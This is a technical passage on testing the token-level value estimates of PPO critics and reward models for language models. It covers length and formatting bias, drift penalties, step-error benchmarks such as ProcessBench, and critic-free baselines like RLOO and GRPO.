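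The older model, based on DeBERTa, scored the correct answer above the wrong one only about half the time when the correct answer was concise, but usually did so when it was wordy. Several of the recent models were more likely to score a correct answer below a wrong one when the correct answer was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. A critic that lowers its value as an answer gets longer may therefore be predicting its reward model correctly.

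A simple correlation between score and length would have missed this overcorrection. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the overcorrected models, still had a correlation of 0.27 on a general test set. Longer responses in such a set can be better for other reasons, so isolating the effect of length requires comparing responses with the same content.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied reward models trained on version 0.2 of the Skywork data, the collection that Nikulkov used for TCRM. They rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, the strength of these features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

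Formatting was an exception, because people mostly agreed with the reward models about it. The preference models tested favored the list version 89.5% of the time. In a sample of the Skywork training pairs where only one response had a list, that response won 65.5% of the time. A critic whose value jumps at the first bullet point may be predicting what people choose.

### What corrections achieve

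Fein and colleagues reduced length bias in reward models without retraining them. They averaged the network's internal representation over wordy answers and over concise ones, took the difference as a "length direction", and removed it before computing the score. For the DeBERTa model, the correlation between score and length on the general test set fell from 0.61 to 0.07. When they scored 64 responses to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation across the five models fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Average accuracy on a standard benchmark hardly changed, at 69.3% compared with 70.1%.

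The same-prompt figure matters more for a critic because advantages compare continuations of the same prefix. Fein and colleagues point out that a correction fitted to responses pooled from many prompts may not work when comparing responses to a single prompt.

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training pairs in which the exaggerated version loses. Disagreement with people's majority choices fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. It fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for formatting, where the original models were already close to people's choices. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve to the relation between length and reward, while *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a term to the reward model's loss that discourages dependence on length.

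After any such correction, the developer has to retrain the critic too. Otherwise it will go on predicting the old scores.

### A penalty that shrinks as the response grows

The target itself depends on length when developers subtract the drift penalty, usually called the KL penalty, from the reward at every token. If $R$ is the reward model's score, the value of a prefix is then

$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s_t] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \log\frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k \mid s_k)} \,\Big|\, s_t\Big].$$

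The second term is the expected remaining penalty. The average log-ratio at each prefix is the KL divergence, which is never negative, so the value never exceeds the expected score.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.05, the log-ratio averages 0.02 nats per token (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms), and the policy has 400 tokens left to write. The penalty term is −0.05 × 0.02 × 400 = −0.4. With 200 tokens left it is −0.2, and at the end it is zero. If the expected score is 1.0 throughout, the value rises from 0.6 to 1.0 with no change in quality. Reading that rise as an improvement in the answer would be a nontrivial mistake, because a score gap of 0.4 corresponds to a 60% chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring response.

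Each token raises the value by 0.001 on average but also incurs a penalty of 0.001, so its average advantage is still zero and the climb in value does not mislead PPO in the same way. But if the policy could end the response 400 tokens early and still score 1.0, the token that ends it would have an advantage of about +0.4. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) notes that the penalty lowers the reward of longer responses and could keep a model from learning to reason at length, so it adds a reward for exploration to compensate.

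Adding the average penalty back to the critic's value removes the penalty's effect and gives an estimate of the expected score. To calculate this average, the log-ratios recorded after the prefix are summed for each rollout, and the mean of the sums is multiplied by $\beta$. Brown and colleagues define the penalty at each prefix as the average over all possible next tokens, which has the same expected total as the sampled log-ratios but less noise. This correction is unnecessary if the penalty is in the policy's loss, as it was for Nikulkov.

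Length limits can have a similar effect. Lambert recommends giving the reward model only responses that reach their end token and penalizing those that run too long. Suppose finished responses average 1.0 and cut-off ones get −1. If a prefix near the limit has a 30% chance of running over, its correct value is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, however good the text is.

### Five tests of the critic

The remaining source is the critic's own error. These tests vary length, position or wording while keeping the content the same, and each is most informative when combined with rollouts from the same prefixes.

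One test is to fit a small regression that predicts the critic's value from the prompt's average value and the number of tokens written so far. If the regression reproduces most of the variation in the critic's values within responses, the critic adds little information about their content. A second test is to subtract the rollout averages from the critic's values and check whether the difference changes with position. For a correct critic, the difference would show no trend on average, even with noisy rollouts. The critics that Yuan and colleagues initialized from reward models gave lower values to shorter prefixes, so they would probably have failed this second test.

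The same kind of predictor is a useful baseline for ranking responses. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark in which people chose the better of two descriptions of the emotions in a video. A predictor given only the lengths of the descriptions and which models had written them scored 65.8, where guessing scores about 50. A trained 7-billion-parameter judge given the text, video and audio scored 66.8. If a position-and-length predictor comes that close to a critic's halfway accuracy, the accuracy isn't evidence that the critic evaluates what the response says.

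One test for length artifacts adds neutral filler to a response, such as "There are a few things to consider here", using one sentence, then two, then four. If the critic's value changes with each addition and the rollout averages don't, the critic is responding to length. If both change, the filler affects the reward or what the policy writes next, so it isn't neutral. It helps to take the filler from the policy's own responses, because a critic may give odd values to text unlike its training data.

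A **paraphrase test** rewords the prefix without changing its meaning. If the critic's value changes but the rollout averages don't, the critic depends on phrasing. Rewording can introduce other changes, so Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite each response with the feature exaggerated and then rewrite it back. They compared these two versions because both had been through the rewriting model.

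Some phrases change the reward. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before correct answers, and the reward models' accuracy at choosing them over wrong ones fell by 22.6 points on average. A critic whose value drops at "I'm not entirely sure" could be predicting this penalty correctly.

If the critic's accuracy comes from length, it will fall when the two responses are equally long. Yang and colleagues kept only pairs whose lengths differed by less than 15%, which left 310 of 1,625. On these pairs, the score of a predictor that used only length fell from 56.1 to 40.0, while a trained text judge's score fell from 66.5 to 65.6. For a critic, the prefixes should also match in length. Nikulkov cut each response at half its own length, so a test on his data should also cut both responses at the same number of tokens.

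**The jump at the end-of-response token.** Suppose the policy ends the response at a given point with probability $p$. Let $R_{\text{end}}$ be the score if it stops there and $V_{\text{cont}}$ the value if it continues. Leaving drift penalties aside, the correct value just before the end token is $V = p\,R_{\text{end}} + (1-p)\,V_{\text{cont}}$, so the jump at that token should be

$$R_{\text{end}} - V = (1-p)\,(R_{\text{end}} - V_{\text{cont}}).$$

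If the policy is 99% likely to stop and continuing would lower the score by a full point, the critic's score should jump by only 0.01 at the end token. A large jump at such an obvious ending means the critic is wrong just before the end, perhaps because it learned to give accurate scores only at the end token. If the policy is only 50% likely to stop, a jump of half a point could be correct. Nikulkov didn't separate obvious endings from uncertain ones, so the jumps he found in TCRM could be either errors or correct.

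### "Rome" and "It is Rome"

Nikulkov gave TCRM several answers to the question "What is the capital of Italy?" The answer "Rome" got the highest final score. In "It is Rome", the score fell during the first two words and rose sharply at "Rome", but it ended lower than for the one-word answer. Nikulkov concludes that the reward model scores direct answers higher than answers with filler.

The final scores support this, since "It is Rome" contains the same information and scores lower. The temporary drop is harder to explain, because nearly every sensible writer will continue "It is" with "Rome". The value after "It is" should therefore already be close to the final score of "It is Rome".

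As a made-up example, suppose "It is Rome" scores 3, a wrong answer scores −3, and 98% of responses that begin with "It is" name Rome. The correct value after "It is" is 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × (−3) = 2.88, so the value should rise by only 0.12 at "Rome". The value after "It is" would be zero only if half of those responses were wrong.

The drop could still be partly correct, because TCRM's values depend on the people and models that wrote its training data, and preference data may contain more wrong answers than a good policy would write. Rollouts from "It is" would show whether the drop is correct for a given policy. If nearly all of them name Rome and score about 3, a much lower value after "It is" is an error by TCRM as a critic. The drift penalty can't have caused the drop, because TCRM was trained without one. People would need to compare the two answers to find out whether the lasting difference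 between them reflects human preferences.

A longer answer, "Rome, also known as The Eternal City", shows the same two effects. Its score fell as the extra phrase began, then partly recovered. Some of the temporary drop makes sense because the phrase could have ended in an error, as it did in another test answer that called Rome "The City of Love". The drop that remained at the end comes from the reward model's final score.

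### Recognizing the writer

From the first half of each response, TCRM picked the preferred response up to 88.9% of the time. It could have done this by identifying which model wrote each response.

Half a response is often enough to identify the model that wrote it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that identified which of five chat models had written a text with 97.1% accuracy. Accuracy was about 50% with a single token and leveled off at around 256 tokens. In a similar test with four smaller models, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0% when the models were asked for short answers, and to 91.4% when they were asked for plain text.

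If one model usually wins, a critic can predict many labels by recognizing that model's responses. In the emotion benchmark, a predictor given only the identities of the models that wrote the two descriptions scored 65.5, and 63.6 on the length-matched pairs, so matching lengths doesn't remove this shortcut. *IsoVRBench* (2026) reports that the identities of the two video generators alone predicted 74.1% to 78.2% of human choices in video benchmarks. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) shows that, for some pairs of language models, length and formatting can separate winning from losing responses almost perfectly when all the winning responses come from one model and all the losing ones from the other.

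Reward models respond to the writing styles of particular language models, though usually weakly. According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), they rank the outputs of the model they were built from slightly higher than other reward models do. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each response was of one language model's writing relative to other models'. The correlation between this measure and the reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models.

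Nikulkov trained TCRM separately on Skywork, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data (HH) and UltraFeedback, then tested each version on all three datasets. In each cell, the first percentage is accuracy halfway through a response and the second is accuracy on the finished response.

| Tested on | Trained on HH | Trained on Skywork | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 66.1 / 72.5 | 58.0 / 62.6 | 54.5 / 56.5 |
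| Skywork | 66.5 / 73.4 | 84.6 / 92.1 | 71.4 / 83.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 66.7 / 72.4 | 71.1 / 75.4 | 76.1 / 81.9 |

The version trained on Skywork falls from 84.6% on its own data to 58.0% on HH. You would expect this drop if it had learned to recognize the writers of the better Skywork responses, which would help little with other writers.

But TCRM's accuracy on finished responses falls slightly further, from 92.1% to 62.6%, so the problem isn't specific to halfway scores. HH also seems harder to predict, since even the version trained on it gets only 66.1% halfway and 72.5% at the end. The people and models that labeled the two datasets may also have used different criteria. Any of these differences could lower the score even if TCRM hasn't learned to recognize anyone.

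The version trained on HH is evidence against the strongest form of the suspicion. It reaches 66.5% halfway through Skywork responses, slightly more than on HH itself. It can't be recognizing particular writers unless the two datasets share them, but it could be using a general cue such as length or formatting.

Yang and colleagues tested this more directly by selecting the 552 pairs in which people had chosen the description from the model that usually lost. The trained judges chose the usual winner in 63% to 80% of these pairs. Only one person had labeled each pair, so some of these labels were probably mistakes, which would make even a good judge look worse on this selection. But if a judge ignored which model wrote each description, random labeling mistakes alone wouldn't make it choose the usual winner so often.

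If a dataset mixes good and bad writers, the writer's identity helps predict the final score, so a correct value for that dataset should depend on it. Relying on it becomes a problem in PPO, where one policy writes every response and its style is almost no help in predicting which response will turn out better. Sun and colleagues found that even when one model used different sampling methods, their classifier told the outputs apart with at most 59.6% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

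A fairer test of TCRM would therefore use pairs in which the same policy wrote both responses. People would compare the finished responses, and the developer would cut both to the same number of tokens and check how often TCRM scored the preferred one higher. Such pairs are often closer in quality, so accuracy should drop somewhat. If accuracy stays high on finished responses but falls to chance halfway through, the original halfway result probably depended on recognizing which policy wrote each response or on length.

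## Compare the values with human judgments of parts

A critic can pass every test against rollouts even if its values don't drop at the sentences a careful reader would call wrong. Checking this requires process labels, which are human judgments of single steps or spans of a response.

### From values to verdicts

In an example from Nikulkov, a problem states that x + y = 3 and that x is greater than y by 1. A solution is correct up to 2y = 2, but its third step is "so y = 2". TCRM's score stayed level over the first two steps and dropped sharply on the tokens that contained the mistake. To repeat this comparison on thousands of solutions, a developer needs a rule for what counts as a sharp drop.

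A level rule marks as the error the first step after which the value is below a cutoff, such as 0.5. A difference rule marks the first step that lowers the value by more than a set amount, and a ratio rule marks the first step that lowers it by more than a set fraction. The choice matters most on hard problems. If the policy solves a problem only 10% of the time, the level rule marks the first step even if it is correct. A difference rule with a cutoff of 0.3 can miss an error there, because a value of 0.10 can't fall by 0.3. A ratio rule could still detect a fall from 0.10 to 0.02.

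The same rule can also produce different results for the same text, depending on the policy. In the rice example, the slip "14 × 150 = 2,000" lowers the value by 0.50 under the careless policy and by 0.05 under the careful one. With a difference cutoff of 0.3, the slip is marked as an error only under the careless policy, although both sets of values are exactly right.

The result also depends on where the steps are divided. If the careless policy writes the slip and its correction in one paragraph, the value goes from 0.60 to 0.90 and the paragraph looks like an improvement. If the slip is spread over two lines, the fall of 0.50 may become two falls of 0.25, both too small to count. False alarms are also more likely in longer solutions. A rule that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps will pass about 77% of correct five-step solutions but only 63% of correct nine-step ones.

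Boundaries between parts can also mislead people. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) includes a solution that an annotator marked as wrong because it had a blank step before the final answer. The researchers considered the solution correct.

### Finding the first error

The best-known test of this kind is *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It contains 3,400 solutions that 12 open language models wrote to problems from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (mostly competition level). For each solution, the model being tested has to identify the first step that contains an error or conclude that there is none. Steps after the first error don't count because their correctness is debatable. In Nikulkov's example, the step after the error, "x = 2 + 1 = 3", follows correctly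 from a wrong value of y.

The original solutions used line breaks inconsistently, so Zheng and colleagues had a language model redraw the step boundaries before people labeled anything.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: how often the model names the right step in faulty solutions, and how often it passes correct ones. A model that passes everything scores zero. For comparison, suppose a guesser flags 70% of all solutions at random and, when a flagged solution is faulty, picks the right step one time in five. Its accuracies are 14% and 30%, which give an F1 of 19.

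The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and could see a reference solution, but they often disagreed. Three annotators labeled each solution, and if they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed. Among the solutions they kept, the first three annotators all agreed on only 67% of the faulty ones for GSM8K and 48% for Omni-MATH, compared with 96% and 80% of the correct ones. When a critic picks a different step from the official label on a hard problem, one of the experts may have picked that step too.

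A critic can also find the right step without understanding what is wrong with it. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that identified the mistaken step in a problem about counting handshakes but misunderstood the mistake, and changed the answer to 22 when it should have been 12. The researchers therefore gave credit only if the model's correction also led to a valid solution. They couldn't apply this test to a critic that outputs only numbers, because it produces no corrections.

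### Scores without step labels

In April 2026, Nikulkov compared several models trained only on labels for whole responses. The table separates GSM8K from the other three collections for the reason given below it.

| Model | Labels used in training | GSM8K | Average of other three | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best step-labeled model, 72B | Each step | 87.3 | 75.3 | 78.3 |
| TCRM, 8B | Final answer correct or not | 68.9 | 36.9 | 44.9 |
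| DPO-style rewards, 8B | Final answer correct or not | 72.1 | 33.6 | 43.2 |
| DPO-style rewards without a reference model, 8B | Final answer correct or not | 57.7 | 37.8 | 42.8 |
| Attention method, 8B | Final answer correct or not | 38.5 | 20.1 | 24.7 |
| TCRM, 8B | General preferences | 30.1 | 21.3 | 23.7 |

For each 8B model, Nikulkov tried difference and ratio rules with various cutoffs and, following Zheng and colleagues, kept the combination with the highest F1 on GSM8K. Because this choice used human step labels, the GSM8K scores are somewhat inflated. On the other three collections, TCRM no longer leads, and the DPO-style model without a reference model scores about the same.

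Tuning the cutoff on GSM8K may also lower the scores on harder problems. GSM8K solutions average about five steps, while those in the two hardest collections average eight or nine, so a cutoff that rarely causes false alarms on GSM8K will cause more of them in those collections.

The mathematics version of TCRM scored 44.9 when Nikulkov used its outputs at the ends of steps and 24.7 when he used the attention method, which distributes the final score according to attention weights. The network therefore had information about the steps that the attention weights didn't recover.

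The labels explain only part of the gap to the best step-labeled model, which is also nine times as large and started from a network specialized in mathematics. Size is probably the smaller factor, since a 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5, compared with 78.3 for the larger model. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues got a higher score, 87.9, by simply asking OpenAI's o1-mini to find the first error.

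### Is it the domain or the kind of label?

The last row matters most to someone training a chat critic. With general preference data, TCRM's score fell to 23.7, not far above the made-up guesser's 19.

The two versions of TCRM used the same starting model and method but different training data. One set contained multi-step mathematics solutions with labels for the final answer, and the other contained preference pairs on general topics. Either the subject matter or the type of label could explain the drop.

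If the domain is responsible, the preference version may have been trained on too few step-by-step solutions to learn what a faulty step looks like. But it scored 67.2 on the mathematics part of RewardBench 2, which tests finished answers, slightly above the ordinary reward model's 65.6. It therefore seems to have more trouble finding the error than judging the result.

The kind of label could matter because a response can lose a comparison for many reasons, including tone or layout. A drop in value at a clumsy sentence may correctly predict the preference but still count as a false alarm on ProcessBench. A solution fails a final-answer check only when its answer is wrong, often because of an incorrect step.

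To separate the explanations, a developer could have people compare whole solutions from the mathematics set, then train one TCRM on their preferences and another on the answer checks. If both scored about 45, the domain would be the cause. Nikulkov didn't run this experiment, so we can't infer much from his 44.9 about what a critic learns from preferences. The 23.7 is also inconclusive for chat, because a critic trained on chat may be better at locating the faults that its own labelers cared about.

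Tests in other subjects would also help. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) lists Big-Bench Mistake, which labels the first error in logical reasoning, and MR-Ben, which covers seven fields including medicine and biology.

### Why outcome labels can produce step verdicts

An older result is much more favorable to outcome-trained models. Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K to predict, after every step, whether the final answer would be correct. People marked the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that states something false or that the writer would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the rest as incorrect. The model's predictions agreed with these human labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time.

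Uesato and colleagues found this somewhat surprising and suspect that the model can recognize a correct step more easily than it can work out the final answer internally. But correct values would produce the same pattern. Suppose a five-step solution goes wrong at step 4, and such mistakes usually lead to a wrong final answer. The correct value is high after each of the first three steps and low after the last two. If values above 0.5 count as "correct" and the rest as "incorrect", they match all five step labels but only two of the outcome labels, which are "incorrect" at every step.

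This depends on wrong steps usually leading to wrong answers. Uesato and colleagues warn that their result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. Even within mathematics, it may be specific to easy problems. Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with correct final answers, but in 18.8% of those for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH.

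The 85% is also closer to the ProcessBench scores than it appears, because it measures accuracy on single steps. The test solutions averaged 5.6 steps, so if the model's errors were independent, it would get every step right in only about 40% of solutions.

Uesato and colleagues also used the model to choose among 96 solutions per problem. This reduced the share of correct-answer solutions with a faulty step from 11.4% to 4.4%, compared with 3.5% for a model trained on human step labels. These figures are averages over two raters. The 4.4% becomes 0.6% if both raters must consider a step faulty, and 8.3% if one is enough. The raters' disagreement is much larger than the 0.9-point difference between the two models.

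### How rollouts mislabel steps

Zhang and colleagues tested whether rollouts could be an inexpensive replacement for human step labels. They sampled eight completions from each step and labeled the step as wrong only if all eight failed.

Suppose a correct step on a hard problem leaves the policy with a 10% chance of success. There is a 43% chance that all eight completions fail and the step gets the label "wrong". An incorrect step from which the policy recovers 10% of the time has a 57% chance of getting the label "correct", because at least one completion succeeds. Sampling more completions wouldn't distinguish the two steps, because their success rates are the same.

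Zhang and colleagues trained models of the same size on three kinds of labels. The rollout and language-model labels covered the same 860,000 responses, while the human labels covered a separate set of about 264,000.

| Source of step labels | ProcessBench F1 | Correct OlympiadBench solutions passed | Accuracy when choosing the best of 8 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 40.1 | 41.3% | 65.9% |
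| Language model as judge | 46.5 | 97.1% | 65.3% |
| People | 56.5 | 87.3% | 64.9% |

The model trained on rollout labels marked errors in more than half of the correct OlympiadBench solutions. You would expect this if it had learned that steps in hard problems usually lead to failure. But a model trained on a different, smaller set of rollout labels erred in the opposite direction, accepting 94% of these correct solutions and finding only 7% of the errors in faulty ones.

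Zhang and colleagues also varied how many of the eight completions had to succeed before a step counted as correct. Requiring more than one made the results worse. The most lenient rule is also the closest to Uesato and colleagues' definition of a major mistake, because it depends only on whether the right answer is still reachable, not on how likely the policy is to reach it. Results also improved when they kept only the solutions where the rollouts and the judging model gave the same location for the error. This filter removed about 60% of the data, yet the resulting model did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels.

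The last column of the table reverses the order of the first. The differences are small, but they fit the two meanings of a step score, because picking a solution with the right answer only requires predicting the outcome.

On Omni-MATH, 259 of the 759 faulty solutions still reached the correct answer, so values could be right about the outcome and miss the errors in these solutions. A model that missed all 259 errors and made no other mistakes would have an F1 of 79, while TCRM scored 28.3. Some of the remaining gap may come from errors that the policy usually corrects, where the true value falls later than the human label. Only rollouts could show how much, and without them there isn't enough evidence to attribute the whole gap to values and human labels measuring different things.

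Even an ordinary reward model can find some errors. Zhang and colleagues scored every prefix with a 72-billion-parameter model designed to score only complete solutions, and it reached 38.9. Several published models trained on step labels scored lower, which reflects the weakness of those labels as much as the ability of the reward model.

### Marking spans in ordinary text

Most chat responses don't consist of steps that are right or wrong. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked people to mark faulty spans in long answers to factual questions. Two people marked each of 300 answers. They seldom chose exactly the same boundaries, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error and whether part of a sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. They agreed more on these questions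 than on which of two whole answers was better. So it makes sense to compare a critic's values with human judgments by sentence or clause, even if the critic gives every token a value.

The instructions also determine what an unmarked span means. Wu and colleagues' annotators didn't check a span for factual errors if they had already marked it as irrelevant. Missing information had no location, so they could only report it for the whole answer. If the policy stops without mentioning something important, a critic's value might drop at the end token, but there would be no span label to check the drop against.

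*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) compares human judgments with those of a model that writes a critique of a response and lists its good and poor spans. Three people checked 100 of the model's outputs in each of three areas and approved 94% for code, 86% for summaries and 82% for open-ended questions. Because they saw the model's spans and reasons together, their approval shows that the choices were defensible, but people marking spans independently might have chosen different ones.

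In a second measurement, agreement was lower than approval might suggest. On the open-ended questions, the model marked only 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as poor, and GPT-4o agreed with 46% of the tokens that the model marked. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4o, which also supplied the model's training labels, rather than agreement with people. Unlike a critic, the model also learned directly from span labels.

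*Text2Grad* reports evidence against labeling single tokens. When every token could receive its own label, about 70% did, and these were mostly verbs and function words. Policies trained on such labels wrote much worse summaries than policies trained on labeled spans.

*From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the better of two dialogue responses also had the better opening when both were cut to the same length. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 did the judging in place of people, so human judgments could differ. The judgments of the openings and the full responses agreed less than 45% of the time after 5 tokens and less than 65% after 50. The 5-token figure is below the 50% expected from coin flips, perhaps because the judges called many of these short openings ties.

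Xie and colleagues treat such disagreement as a problem and remove the training pairs in which a reference reward model prefers the losing response's opening. This makes sense for scores that should reflect the quality of the fragment, but it would be a mistake for a critic, because its predictions have to account for good openings that lead to bad responses.

None of these studies tests the token values of a PPO critic against spans that people marked. The closest evidence is the 23.7 for TCRM, which concerns mathematics and a model trained without PPO.

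### Running the comparison on a chat critic

A developer could run the missing test with a few hundred responses from the current policy. Two people independently mark the faulty sentences, and the developer computes how often a marked sentence lowers the critic's value more than an unmarked sentence from the same response. Random guessing would give about 50%. Comparing sentences within one response removes differences between prompts, and choosing unmarked sentences from similar positions reduces the effect of any drift in the value over the response. The developer also doesn't need to choose a cutoff for how large a drop counts as a fault.

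Agreement between the two annotators sets a realistic upper limit for the critic. If one annotator's marks predict the other's only 75% of the time, we shouldn't expect 90% from the critic. Checking whether the value falls one sentence late is also useful, since some critics seem to lower it at the words that reveal a mistake rather than at the mistake itself.

Where the critic and the annotators disagree, rollouts from before and after the sentence can show why:

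| People fault the sentence | Average return falls | Critic's value falls | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The critic missed a costly fault |
| Yes | No | No | The policy usually repairs the fault, or the reward ignores it |
| No | Yes | Yes | People overlooked a fault, or the reward model penalizes something they don't mind |
| No | No | Yes | The critic is wrong |

Only the first and last rows count against the critic. In the second row, asking people to compare finished responses with and without the fault would show whether the reward model should have penalized it. In the third, asking a new annotator specifically about a fault in the sentence would help distinguish an oversight from a quirk of the reward model.

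## Decide what the values can be used for

A critic that misses half the faults in a response can still help train a policy, but it would be a poor guide for someone deciding which sentence to fix. The table lists four uses for a critic's values, from least to most demanding.

| Use | What the critic has to get right | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline in PPO, λ = 1 | The general level of the final score | Lower error than the prompt's average reward |
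| Advantages in PPO, λ below 1 | Differences between possible next prefixes | Ranking of next steps against rollouts, and no trend in the error along the response |
| Steering what the policy writes | The same differences, in text picked for its high value | Those checks, filler and paraphrase tests, and human comparisons of the steered responses |
| Locating faults for a reader | Each individual drop | All of these, and agreement with the sentences people mark |

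### A wrong baseline adds noise

At λ = 1, a token's advantage is the return minus the critic's value for the prefix before the token. A number subtracted in this way is called a baseline. Leaving PPO's clipping aside for now, the average update to the policy is

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(R - b(s_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $R$ is the return, $b$ the baseline, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ the change in the weights that makes the token more likely. To find the baseline's share of this average at a prefix $s$, write $p_a$ for the probability that the policy picks token $a$ there. The gradient of $\log p_a$ is $\nabla p_a / p_a$, so the share is

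$$b(s)\sum_a p_a\,\frac{\nabla p_a}{p_a} = b(s)\,\nabla\sum_a p_a = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1.

The proof requires only that the baseline $b$ not depend on the token chosen at $s$ or on anything after it, so even a badly wrong critic leaves the average update unchanged. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the baseline affects how noisy the gradient estimate is but does not change the agent's objective.

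The noise can still greatly increase the number of responses the developer needs. If the correct value is $m$, the mean squared advantage is $\text{Var}(R) + (m-b)^2$. The four basil rollouts had a variance of 2, so a critic that is off by 1 raises the mean squared advantage to 3, and the developer needs roughly 50% more responses for an equally precise update. A critic that is off by 10 raises it to 102, and the developer needs about 50 times as many.

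For this use, a critic can provide most of the benefit by learning only how hard each prompt is. In the earlier example with easy and hard prompts, such a critic removed 81% of the variance without reading the response. But averaging the rewards of a few sibling responses gives a similar baseline without a second network. *EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when rewards are sparse, a learned critic can add more noise than it removes. Its algorithm uses explained variance to choose between the critic and an average of sampled rewards. An explained variance below zero means that a constant would be a better baseline than the critic.

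### Below λ = 1, errors after the token matter

Let $e(s)$ be the critic's output minus the correct value, with $e = 0$ once the response has ended. Substituting this into the GAE formula with $\gamma = 1$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A_t \mid s_t,a_t] = A^\pi(s_t,a_t) - e(s_t) + (1-\lambda)\sum_{l \ge 0}\lambda^l\,\mathbb{E}[e(s_{t+1+l}) \mid s_t,a_t].$$

The error $e(s_t)$ is the same whichever token is chosen, so it drops out of the average update like any other baseline. The errors in the sum come after the token and can depend on which token is chosen, so they bias the update.

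Suppose the basil answer has two tokens left. The policy writes "daily" or "sparingly", each half the time, and then ends the response. Answers with "daily" score 0 and answers with "sparingly" score 2. The critic correctly outputs 1 before the choice, but wrongly outputs 1.5 after "daily" and 0.5 after "sparingly". The advantage of "daily" is (1.5 − 1) + λ(0 − 1.5), or 0.5 − 1.5λ.

| | "daily" | "sparingly" |
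|---|---|---|
| Correct advantage | −1 | +1 |
| λ = 1 | −1 | +1 |
| λ = 0.95 | −0.93 | +0.93 |
| λ = 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| λ = 0.95, score arrives 100 tokens later | +0.49 | −0.49 |

At λ = 0, PPO makes the bad advice more likely. At λ = 0.95, the score comes soon enough to correct the critic, but it wouldn't if the response went on for another 100 tokens and the critic's values stayed wrong throughout. In a long response, raising λ from 0.9 to 0.95 averages the critic's errors over about 20 tokens instead of 10. The weights in the sum still add up to nearly 1, so this doesn't halve the error. Averaging over more tokens helps if the errors fluctuate, but not if they persist.

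An error that is the same after every possible token does no harm, except when one of those tokens ends the response. That token gets the real score instead of the critic's estimate, so a critic whose values are all 0.5 too high makes continuing look up to 0.5 better than stopping.

Su and colleagues prove a convergence bound for PPO in which the critic also contributes no bias to the policy at λ = 1. Developers often accept some bias to reduce noise, as Yuan and colleagues did on long mathematics solutions.

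### Clipping and normalization blur the result

PPO usually takes several updates on the same batch. To keep the policy from moving too far, it ignores a token once the token's probability has changed by more than a set fraction, often 20%, in the direction its advantage favors. A wrong baseline can change the sign of a token's advantage, and therefore whether PPO ignores that token.

In the two-token example, suppose the critic outputs 3 before the choice instead of 1. At λ = 1, the advantages are then −3 and −1. They still differ by 2, so the first update is right on average. But once the probability of "daily" has fallen by 20%, clipping removes its term, while the term for "sparingly", the better token, keeps lowering that token's probability. With the correct baseline, clipping would have removed both terms. Su and colleagues prove a bound in which the terms for clipping and for reusing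 a batch remain even at λ = 1.

Many implementations also subtract the batch's average advantage and divide by the standard deviation. If the critic's values are 1 too high on half the prefixes and 1 too low on the rest, a standard deviation of 1.41 rises to 1.73, and dividing by it shrinks the useful part of the update by 18%. Su and colleagues leave normalization out of their analysis and note that it would need its own bias term.

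### Training without a critic

Any number that doesn't depend on the chosen token can serve as a baseline, so developers don't need a critic to get one. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several responses to the same prompt and subtracts the average score of the other responses from each response's score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) subtracts the average score of the whole group and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

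GRPO's average includes the response's own score, which breaks the independence condition, but for a group of $G$ responses

$$R_i - \bar R = \frac{G-1}{G}\Big(R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j\Big).$$

Before the division, the two methods therefore differ only by a constant factor. Han and Hu note that the learning rate absorbs this factor. For basil scores of 2, 2, −1 and 1, subtracting the group average gives advantages of 1, 1, −2 and 0.

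Subtracting the group average suits preference rewards in one respect, because it removes the reward model's arbitrary offset for each prompt, which a critic would have to learn.

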